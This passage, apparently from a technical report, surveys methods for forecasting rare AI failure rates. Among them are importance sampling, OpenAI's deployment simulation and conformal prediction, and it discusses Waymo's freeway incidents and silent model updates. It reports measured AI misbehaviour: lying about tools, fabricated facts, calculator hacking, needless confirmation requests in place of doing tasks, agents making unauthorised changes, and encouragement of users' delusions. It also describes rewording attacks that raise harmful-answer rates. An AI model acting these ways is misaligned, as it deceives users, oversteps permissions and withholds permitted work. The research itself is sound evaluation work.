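A line fitted to ten scores is noisy, and the noise tends to push forecasts up. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the method forecasts too high on average even if the true tail is straight. The fit assumes that one query in 1,001 exceeds the highest of 1,000 scores, but usually fewer do, so the forecast rises too fast as the deployment grows. For a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast equals the top score expected in a deployment 4.6 times that size. In the example, this bias would nearly double the forecast for 100,000 queries. A different rule for assigning a rarity to each score removes the bias but leaves most of the noise.

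The tail may also bend away from the line. The forecast is too high if the scores approach a ceiling, because the line continues past it, and too low if the scores grow faster than the line. Schwarzer and Niekum tried five scores on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. With 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, the average forecast was too high for four of them, including answer length and toxicity. For one score, based on offensive words, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that the method will overestimate the risk.

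The most dangerous errors come from kinds of query that the test misses. Suppose one query in 5,000 uses a trick that often elicits the behaviour. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing no such query, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about 20. The line then describes only the other queries, and the forecast may be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum used WildChat prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. At the deployment size where its forecast was worst, each of the eleven models exceeded the forecast by a median factor of between 5 and 246. They used only 44 test prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues, so the errors may be smaller in larger tests.

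Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Testing on recent production traffic makes this more plausible but does not guarantee it. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures of distance and still have tails that are arbitrarily far apart, if the deployment is large enough. Comparing ordinary queries therefore cannot rule out a large error in the forecast.

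If deployment queries are at most ten times as likely as test queries to exceed any high score, the company can allow for the difference by forecasting as if there were ten times as many queries. In the example, this raises the forecast for 100,000 queries from 2.1% to 5.4%. The company would have to justify the factor of ten from what it knows about its users.

Rare behaviour is hardest to estimate when users adapt. Someone who finds a query that works 2.1% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once if they send it 100 times. Users can also reword their requests. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 innocent rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request, the most effective rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. If users keep whatever works, deployment queries become riskier than the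 test queries, and the forecast is too low. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither adaptive users nor a shift in the distribution of queries.

### Sampling where failures are common

A forecaster can avoid extrapolating by testing more heavily where failures are common and then correcting for the uneven sampling. The simplest version is stratified sampling, which divides the traffic into groups of known size, tests each group separately and weights the results by size. Suppose the agent has administrator access to a production database in 1% of sessions and deletes the database in 1% of those, for an overall rate of 0.01%. A random test of 1,000 sessions would include about ten with that access and probably no deletions. If the company instead gives the agent access in 900 of the 1,000 tests, it can expect about nine deletions. Multiplying the deletion rate in those 900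 tests by the group's 1% share of sessions estimates the group's contribution to the overall rate.

However, the other 100 tests must cover 99% of the traffic. If none of them shows the behaviour, the company can conclude only that the rate there is below about 3%, which is 300 times the overall rate it is trying to estimate. The company needs another reason to believe that the rate in those sessions is close to zero, such as the agent having no permission to delete databases in them.

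Importance sampling works without fixed groups. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $x$ to some query, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The forecaster draws answers from an altered model, which gives them probabilities $q(x)$ and fails more often. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ does not change the total:

$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_x p(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)$$

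So the forecaster can average $h(x)$ over the altered model's answers if they weight each harmful answer by $p(x)/q(x)$. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered one does so once in ten. If every harmful answer is 1,000 times more likely under the altered model, each has a weight of 0.001. A sample of 500 answers would contain about 50 harmful ones, so the estimate would be 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000, with a standard error of about 13% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need more than 500,000 answers to get the same standard error.

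In practice the weights vary and the savings are smaller. Angell and colleagues make the altered model by shifting the original's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They find this direction by comparing the model's activity on harmful and harmless examples. They matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and also used such estimates to predict the worst query in a larger set. But they split their rewordings at random, so versions of nearly every request were probably in both sets. The predictions were accurate for new wordings, which are easier to predict than new kinds of request.

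*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the same idea to inputs. It uses a small number of runs to learn which inputs tend to cause errors and then concentrates its sampling on them. For models with error rates of 0.01% to 0.1%, the standard errors were about 1% of the estimates.

The formula requires $q(x)$ to be above zero for every harmful answer the original model can give, but this doesn't guarantee a good estimate from a finite sample. If the altered model almost never produces the original's typical failures, most samples will contain none of them and the estimate will be far too low. Occasionally a sample will contain one with a very large weight, and the estimate will be far too high. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found both errors when they estimated how often a model writes insecure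 code. In two cases, the altered model's failures included none of the insecure programs that the original had written in direct tests. The importance sampling estimate was 1.3% of the directly measured rate in one case and 11 times that rate in the other.

Reichherzer and colleagues' alternative also extrapolates, but over how far safety training is reversed. Safety training shifts the probabilities a model gives to each next word. They reverse that shift by increasing amounts until failures are common, measure the failure rate there, and follow a straight line in the logarithm of the rate back to the trained model. The slope is calculated from the word probabilities of the sampled failures, so one batch of about 1,000 graded answers is enough. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, at rates down to a few in 100,000. Importance sampling was often more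 accurate when the altered model reproduced the original's failures. Both estimates can be calculated from the same batch, and if they differ greatly, at least one is wrong. The evidence so far comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, and short pieces of code.

These methods need the model's word probabilities or internal activity, which outside auditors of a commercial model often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, so a probability of one in a million becomes six steps of one in ten. Each step keeps the prompts with the most extreme answers and generates similar ones. With as few as 200 queries, the researchers estimated how often models such as GPT-5.4 produce excessively long answers. But their prompts come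 from random points in another model's vocabulary, so they present the results as a standard for comparing models, not as rates to expect in deployment.

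## Forecasting a new model version from an old version's traffic

A deployment rate depends on which contexts the system will meet and on how it acts in each of them. Let $q(x)$ be the share of next month's sessions that have context $x$, and let $r(x)$ be the probability that the agent makes an unauthorised change in that context. The overall rate is

$$R = \sum_x q(x)\,r(x)$$

An old log contains evidence about both parts. If only the mix of work changes, the company can keep its old estimates of $r(x)$ and adjust the shares. If it replaces the model, it has to measure $r(x)$ again, but it may be able to reuse the old contexts.

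### Reweighting the old log

Suppose context $x$ had share $p(x)$ in the old log. Multiplying and dividing by $p(x)$, as in importance sampling, gives

$$R = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,r(x)$$

The forecaster can therefore give each old session the weight $q(x)/p(x)$ and average the weighted outcomes.

The company's log has unauthorised changes in 80 of its 8,000 bug fixes and 120 of its 2,000 sessions of server and database work. If the company expects server and database work to rise from 20% to 40% of sessions, each bug fix gets a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and each server or database session a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2. The weighted number of sessions with unauthorised changes is 0.75 × 80 + 2 × 120 = 300 out of 10,000, so the forecast is 3% instead of 2%.

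Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. If sessions are independent, the standard error rises from 0.14 percentage points for the old rate to 0.22 for the reweighted one, because the 2,000 server sessions account for most of the forecast. If server work had made up only 1% of the old log, each of the 100 server sessions would have a weight of 40, and the standard error would be about 0.95 points.

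The method assumes that behaviour within each context stays the same (covariate shift), which can fail if the contexts are too broad. Suppose half of next month's server sessions come from people who have never run a server, and the agent oversteps in 10% of those. The overall rate will be 3.8%, even though the agent treats each request as before. The company could split server work by the user's experience, but each narrower category would contain fewer old sessions.

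Reweighting fails for contexts that are absent from the old log, because $p(x)$ is zero and the weight is undefined. Suppose the company gives the agent a web browser, and 10% of next month's sessions use it. If the other 90% continue at a rate of 2%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%, and a longer log of sessions without browsers would not narrow that range. To narrow it, the company has to make an assumption about browser sessions. If it assumes they are no riskier than server work, the maximum falls to 2.4%.

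As a partial check, the weights should average 1 over the old log. Here they average 0.9 because a tenth of the new sessions have no counterpart in that log. This check works only for new contexts that the company already expects.

### Simulating a deployment

A new model may act differently in every context, so the old outcomes no longer provide reliable estimates of $r(x)$. Williams and colleagues keep the old contexts and measure the new model's behaviour in them, a method they call deployment simulation:

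1. They sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, which they call the prefix, and discard the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and freeze a grading prompt for each one.
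5. The fraction of simulated responses that a grader flags becomes the forecast for that behaviour.
6. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations and compare the rates.

Suppose the company does this with a new version of its agent and finds unauthorised changes in 2% of bug fixes and 3% of server sessions. With the old mix of work, the forecast is 2.2%. If the company also expects the share of server work to double, it can reweight the simulated sessions to match, which raises the forecast to 2.4%.

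The simulation covers only one response. The earlier replies in each prefix come from the old model, so the method would miss an agent that gains a little more access in every turn until it has too much. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, but they were forecasting chat behaviour, and a single chat reply can do less damage than an agent's long series of actions.

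The method also cannot measure very rare behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues avoid forecasts of exactly zero by estimating the rate as $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$, where $K$ is the number of flagged responses out of $N$, so a sample of 200,000 with no flagged responses gives a forecast of 0.25 per 100,000.

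The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate, and most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as lying about tools. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the outcomes could not have influenced the new forecasts. The main results use these April forecasts, which the team did not produce entirely before release.

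The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. In retrospect, it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. This is only one success, with a fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence that the audit would catch other kinds of misbehaviour.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 responses. Fabricated facts are claims that the model presented as true although its own reasoning indicated otherwise. Confirmation hacking means asking for unnecessary confirmation instead of doing the task.

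| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but that tripled too, making the calculator hacking forecast too low by a factor of 21.

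Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates was 0.91. A high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviours are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

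Williams and colleagues compared the two with a logarithmic score. If a forecaster gives probability $p$ to a behaviour that then occurs in $K$ of $N$ responses, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\Big]$$

Lower scores are better, and the score is high when something happens that the forecaster considered nearly impossible. Such errors would barely affect the Brier score at these rates. The calculator-hacking forecast would receive a Brier penalty of about one ten-millionth.

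The simulation scored better than the previous rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly worse on average. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur by chance 66% of the time ($p = 0.66$). The simulation's better score for lying about tools and its worse score for fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

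Williams and colleagues attribute the result partly to how little GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2 in many categories. The simulation was closer to the new model's actual rate than the previous rate was in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Simulation is most useful to a company when a new model behaves very differently from the old one, which is also when a forecast matters most.

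OpenAI's system cards already report results on "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, for nine of the harmful-content categories. Across three upgrades, the real rate in a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were in the extremism category, where no version failed on any prompt, so the test could not show a change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times.

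A developer deciding on a release does not yet know which rates will change a lot, so it cannot count on a 92% success rate. It does know which simulated rates have changed, and in the 12 published cases where the simulated rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the direction was right in 10.

The evidence that simulation forecasts the rate itself better than challenging prompts do depends on the version of the forecasts. The comparison gave $p = 0.13$ for the pre-release forecasts and $p = 0.006$ for the revised ones. After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found and corrected an error in the challenging-prompt estimates. The final value is $p = 0.047$, which they do not count as confirmation.

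These forecasts came without intervals, but their errors can be used to estimate intervals for later forecasts. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the observed rate, and 19 were within a factor of four. A forecaster could attach those ranges to the next set of forecasts, but with much less confidence than 20 independent results would justify. All 20 errors come from one model and one simulation, so a fault in the simulation could make many forecasts wrong at once. Twelve of the 20 forecasts were too low, including eight of the eleven for harmful content.

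### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model runs. Let $r(\text{new}\to\text{old})$ be the rate when the new model answers prefixes from the old model's traffic, and let $r(\text{new})$ be its real rate after release. Once the new model has traffic of its own, the researchers can also simulate it on that traffic. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

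$$\frac{r(\text{new}\to\text{old})}{r(\text{new})} = \frac{r(\text{new}\to\text{old})}{r(\text{new}\to\text{new})}\times\frac{r(\text{new}\to\text{new})}{r(\text{new})}$$

The ratio $r(\text{new}\to\text{old})/r(\text{new}\to\text{new})$ measures prefix shift, because the conversations change while the model and the simulation stay the same. The other ratio on the right measures environment fidelity, because the conversations come from the same deployment while the simulation replaces the real service. If one ratio is too high and the other too low, the errors partly cancel.

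Williams and colleagues found that the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated responses and the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed it.

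A developer can check for this problem before release by simulating the current model on its own traffic. If the simulated rate of some behaviour is a tenth of the known rate, the developer should not trust the simulation's forecast of that behaviour for the next model.

Prefix shift was small in this study, but people used all of these models in the same chat product. Williams and colleagues warn that the results do not show the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. If the company's new agent has a browser and the old one did not, the old prefixes contain no requests that depend on browsing. Simulation has the same gap as reweighting, because generating more responses to old requests does not add the missing browsing requests.

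The age of the prefixes matters too. The study sampled from long periods to get broad coverage, although rates often changed during a single deployment. Only in the quarter of categories that varied most did they change more from one model to the next. Suppose server work grew steadily from 20% to 40% of the company's sessions over the past year. Prefixes from the whole year would represent a mix with 30%, while prefixes from the last month would be close to the current 40%. Williams and colleagues now think that recent prefixes might have been better. (Drift whose cause nobody knows needs the methods of the next section.)

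### Agents with tools, and auditors without logs

Simulating an agent is harder than simulating a chatbot because an agent's behaviour depends on files, servers and websites that have changed since the original session. An unreleased model with access to live systems could also cause the harm that the forecaster wants to estimate. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the result of each tool call. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used the coding agent Codex.

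The model that replaced the tools had four aids. It could read the original session, run commands in a copy of the codebase from that time, look up similar tool calls in a database, and read network services without changing them. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw one real and one simulated ending and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the model had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

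Realistic tool results do not guarantee accurate misalignment rates. Williams and colleagues checked the rates more directly by having GPT-5.4 repeat the last part of its own sessions. OpenAI describes the resulting rates as just about within the error bars of the real ones. But this check used the same model throughout, so it did not test a new model on an old model's sessions. When a new model takes a different path, for example by opening a server that the old model left alone, the original session is less useful for simulating tool results. Sessions where the new model diverges like this matter most for forecasting unauthorised changes.

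Outside auditors cannot see private traffic. To measure how much this matters, Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's recent conversations with 100,000 from WildChat, which date from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time.

An outside auditor would usually also lack the model's private reasoning, which the graders read when they look for dishonesty. Without it, the average WildChat error for dishonest behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models unusually well, because its conversations came from people using earlier versions of ChatGPT. An auditor could therefore use public data to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to detect a 50% increase in the rate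 of one failure.

### Waymo's streets and freeways

Driverless cars provide a longer record of forecasts across contexts. Waymo runs them as taxis in several American cities, and by June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had.

That comparison relies on reweighting because human crash rates vary by place. By Waymo's figures to March 2026, human drivers have 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 2.03 in Phoenix. Waymo weights the human rate in each part of a city by the miles its own cars drive there. Applying the same weighting across its five cities gives a human rate of 3.91, compared with 0.71 for Waymo. The contexts are still fairly broad. For example, crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for this because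 the data on human mileage are annual averages.

On streets where Waymo's cars already drove, past crash rates have predicted later crashes well. Suppose a forecaster had multiplied the injury-crash rates that Waymo published for four cities up to December 2025 by the miles its cars drove in each city over the next three months. The forecast would have totalled about 33 crashes. The later figures imply about 29, and chance could easily explain the difference.

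The published comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo had driven too few miles on them. Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* from NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between the cones of a lane closure near San Francisco. Waymo stopped its freeway rides, recalled 3,871 vehicles to change their software, and resumed the rides in July.

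On 5 November, three cars entered another construction zone, and the next day a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the DMV's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

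These incidents are consistent with the crash record, which covers a different event in different contexts. A car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything is not counted as a crash. Reweighting the street record could not have made it cover freeway closures, because part of the fault was specific to freeways. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Waymo's explanation that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone.

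The number of cars also overstates the evidence about how often this happens. The 13 incidents in April and May fell on only three dates, and the cars shared software, so a closure that the software misread could catch several of them. The public statements do not give the number of closures that the cars handled correctly, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. The software change in the summer made earlier successes and failures less relevant.

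The DMV will consider lifting the ban when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In effect, the DMV is asking for an estimate of $r(x)$ in the contexts where the cars failed. By the 3/n rule, Waymo would need about 300 independent closures without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars fail at fewer than 1% of them, no matter how many more miles they drive on city streets.

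## Updating forecasts when behaviour drifts in an unknown way

Reweighting and simulation work when the company knows what is changing, but often it doesn't. The share of sessions taken up by difficult work may grow without anyone measuring it, and the supplier may change the model without announcing it. The forecaster then sees only that recent outcomes differ from older ones, and has to decide how much past data to use.

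### How often deployed systems change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines nine companies that sell access to their models. A silent update is a change to the model, or to the prompts, filters and tools around it, that affects users and isn't publicly disclosed. All nine companies offer versioned model names, but none publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model being served is the one that was evaluated for safety. Some names also stay the same when the model changes. DeepSeek, for example, has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the underlying model several times.

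In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often hosted models change. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, each of which is one model as served by one provider. They recorded the probabilities the model gave to the first word or word fragment of its answer. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes come at random at that rate, a company that uses one endpoint has about a 7% chance of a change in the next month. The rate varied by provider, from 2.2 per endpoint per year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI. No provider confirmed a specific change, though Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly.

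A change in word probabilities may not matter to users, but some changes in behaviour have been large. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how OpenAI's "gpt-5-chat-latest" responds to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In August 2025, harmful behaviours such as encouraging the delusion were about ten times as common as helpful ones such as disagreeing. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. The study compared 14 conversations from each date and took the August ones from another project. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) objects that neither this study nor earlier ones state how small a change they could have detected. That omission matters less for a reversal this large than for a small shift, which could be ordinary variation in an unchanged model's answers. In a 2023 study,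 repeated answers from the same model version differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

Changes can also overlap. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic reduced its coding agent's default amount of reasoning on 4 March 2026 and restored it on 7 April. A bug that made the agent forget its earlier reasoning lasted from 26 March to 10 April. An instruction to write less, which lowered one evaluation score by 3%, was in place from 16 to 20 April. A six-week log ending on 20 April would have covered five combinations of these settings. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and users noticed them sooner. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit of 6,852 session files in which one user, Stella Laurenzo, found that the agent had shifted from reading code first to editing it first.

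Some changes affect only part of the traffic. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that initially sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. After a routine adjustment, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so the fault affected some users repeatedly and others not at all.

A system could also drift because it learns from its users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change with every correction. Most users who object to a refusal have legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it. In January 2026 the piece described such learning as still some way off for leading models.

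### How long a window to use

The simplest response to drift is to average the behaviour's rate over only the last few weeks. A short window contains few sessions, so its average is noisy, while a long one includes sessions from when the rate was different.

Suppose a smaller product built on the company's agent handles 500 sessions a week. The rate of unauthorised changes is about 2% and rises by 0.05 percentage points a week. The forecaster averages the last $w$ weeks to predict the next one. The newest week in the window is one week older than the week being forecast and the oldest is $w$ weeks older, so the average age is $(w+1)/2$ weeks. With $m$ sessions a week, a rate $p$ and a weekly rise $d$, the expected squared error in the forecast rate is

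$$\frac{p(1-p)}{mw} + \left(\frac{d(w+1)}{2}\right)^2$$

The first term is sampling error, which falls as the window grows, and the second is the squared error from using old data. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$w^2(w+1) = \frac{2p(1-p)}{md^2}$$

The right-hand side is about 314, so the best window is six to seven weeks. All errors in the table are in percentage points.

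| Window | Sampling error | Error from old data | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| 3 weeks | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 6 weeks | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 7 weeks | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 13 weeks | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 26 weeks | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Half a year of data is slightly worse than a single week. More traffic shortens the best window, which is about three weeks at 4,000 sessions a week.

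Correlation between a user's sessions affects the error more than it affects the best window length. If the same users return every week, their habits add the same error to a window of any length, so the best length hardly changes. If each week brings new users with 25 sessions each and a within-user correlation of 0.1, each week contains less evidence, and the best window is about ten weeks.

The formula requires a value for $d$, which the forecaster rarely knows. An upper limit on $d$ is enough, because the error from old data is largest when the rate moves steadily in one direction at the maximum speed. A wrong limit leads to the wrong window length. For example, at a drift of 0.2 points a week, a six-week window has an error of about 0.75 points, compared with 0.54 for the best window of two to three weeks.

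If the forecaster expected the rise to stay steady, they could fit a straight line to the past 26 weeks and extend it by one week, with an error of only about 0.25 points. But the line would keep rising even if the company fixed the cause.

### Discounting old data and looking for sudden changes

Exponential discounting gives each week a fixed fraction of the weight of the week after it. With a fraction of 0.75, the forecaster updates the estimate by a simple rule:

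$$\text{new estimate} = 0.75 \times \text{old estimate} + 0.25 \times \text{latest week's rate}$$

Discounting gives the latest week 25% of the weight, the one before about 19%, and so on. The average age of the data is four weeks and the sampling error equals that of 3,500 sessions, exactly as in a seven-week window, so the two methods are equally accurate under steady drift. Seven weeks after a sudden jump, the window contains no data from before the jump, but discounting still gives that data 13% of the weight.

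Model updates are more likely to cause jumps than steady drift. A forecaster who can date the jump can start afresh from there, but a jump in the rate of a rare event takes a long time to detect. Suppose the rate rises from 2% to 3% overnight. The company compares the latest four weeks with the four before them and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds three standard errors. Even if the jump falls exactly between the two periods, the chance of an alarm is only about one in four.

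A change in the model is easier to look for than a change in a rare behaviour. Chauvin and colleagues measured word probabilities hourly, compared the latest 24 readings with the previous 24, and averaged the differences in log probability. They flagged a change if this average was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean. In tests with small models, the underlying comparison could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

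Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return word probabilities. For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where the model's two most likely first words have almost equal probabilities. When the model is set to choose its most likely word, even a tiny change to the model can switch which word it outputs, so an observer can detect the change from the output alone.

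Such a probe detects changes only in the part of the system it tests. The three Claude Code problems of 2026 did not affect Anthropic's general model service, so a probe of that service would have missed all of them. An alarm also gives the date of a change but not its effect on the forecast. If the rate has jumped by less than about 0.6 points, six weeks of old data still predict it better than one week of new data.

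### Conformal prediction

A forecaster who does not trust any formula for the error can instead measure how wrong past forecasts were. Conformal prediction turns those errors into a prediction set, a range or list of outcomes that should contain the actual outcome with a chosen probability.

Suppose the forecaster has predicted the weekly number of sessions with unauthorised changes for 19 weeks and recorded how far off each prediction was. If the 19 old errors and the next one are exchangeable, the next error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It is therefore among the 18 smallest with probability 18/20, or 90%. If the 18th smallest past error is six sessions and the new forecast is ten, the 90% prediction set runs from 4 to 16 (ties can only raise the coverage). In general, for $n$ past errors and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the half-width of the set is the error with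 rank

$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up.

The argument holds for any shape of distribution and however bad the forecasts are, although bad forecasts lead to wide sets. It is of little use for a rare yes-or-no event in a single session, because a set that contains only "no unauthorised change" already has 98% coverage. It is more useful for forecasting counts, costs and durations.

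Drift breaks exchangeability. If the rate jumps from 2% to 4%, the expected count becomes 20, and the set from 4 to 16 contains the outcome only about a fifth of the time.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, reduce the loss by giving old errors less weight. The forecaster fixes a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each past week in advance, and gives the coming week, whose error is unknown, a weight of 1. The half-width is then the smallest value for which the past errors no larger than it hold at least $1-\alpha$ of the total weight. If the weeks are independent, coverage falls short of $1-\alpha$ by at most

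$$\frac{\sum_i w_i \cdot 2D_i}{1+\sum_i w_i}$$

$D_i$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of week $i$ and the coming week, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The general result also covers dependent weeks, replacing $2D_i$ with the distance between the distribution of the whole sequence and its distribution after week $i$ and the coming week are swapped.

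Suppose the distance is 0.002 for last week and grows by 0.002 for each further week into the past. With 100 equally weighted weeks, a set that aims for 90% coverage could lose 20 points, so the guarantee is only 70%. If each week instead has 95% of the weight of the week after it, the loss is at most about seven points. But heavier discounting soon leaves too little data. At 80%, the total weight is only five times that of the coming week, so the past errors carry four fifths of the total. That is less than the 90% target, so the set has to include every possible count.

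If the data are exchangeable, the weighted method keeps its full coverage. In an experiment with Australian electricity data, Barber and colleagues found that its coverage stayed close to 90% over a long stretch in which ordinary conformal prediction fell far below that level. However, the forecaster cannot calculate the bound from the log, because it depends on how much the coming week will differ from the past. If the model changes tomorrow, every past week may be far from the new distribution, and then no choice of weights helps.

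After an update, the company can collect fresh outcomes. Nine are enough for a 90% prediction set based on the largest of the nine errors. Collecting nine takes nine weeks for a weekly count, but may take only minutes for a quantity measured in every session. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses part of a small fresh sample to learn where the old model's predictions fail, and the rest to set the coverage. Average coverage can hide concentrated failures. The paper describes a model that has memorised 90% of cases and fails on all the others, yet still achieves 90% coverage.

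### Adjusting the sets after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, assumes nothing about how the data change. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse a version with these steps:

1. The forecaster chooses a score between 0 and $B$ that measures how badly an outcome fits the forecast.
2. The prediction set contains every outcome with a score of at most $q_t$, the current threshold.
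3. The forecaster sees the outcome and records $e_t = 1$ if it fell outside the set and $e_t = 0$ if it fell inside.
4. The threshold moves by a step that depends on the result:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta(e_t-\alpha)$$

For the weekly count, let the score be the error divided by 20 sessions, capped at 1, so $B = 1$. The step size $\eta$ is 0.05 and the target miss rate $\alpha$ is 10%. The set grows by 0.9 sessions on each side after a miss and shrinks by 0.1 on each side after a success. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the threshold has no net change when a tenth of the outcomes are misses.

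The proof adds up the updates. Every change in the threshold is $\eta$ times a term in the miss count, so after $T$ forecasts

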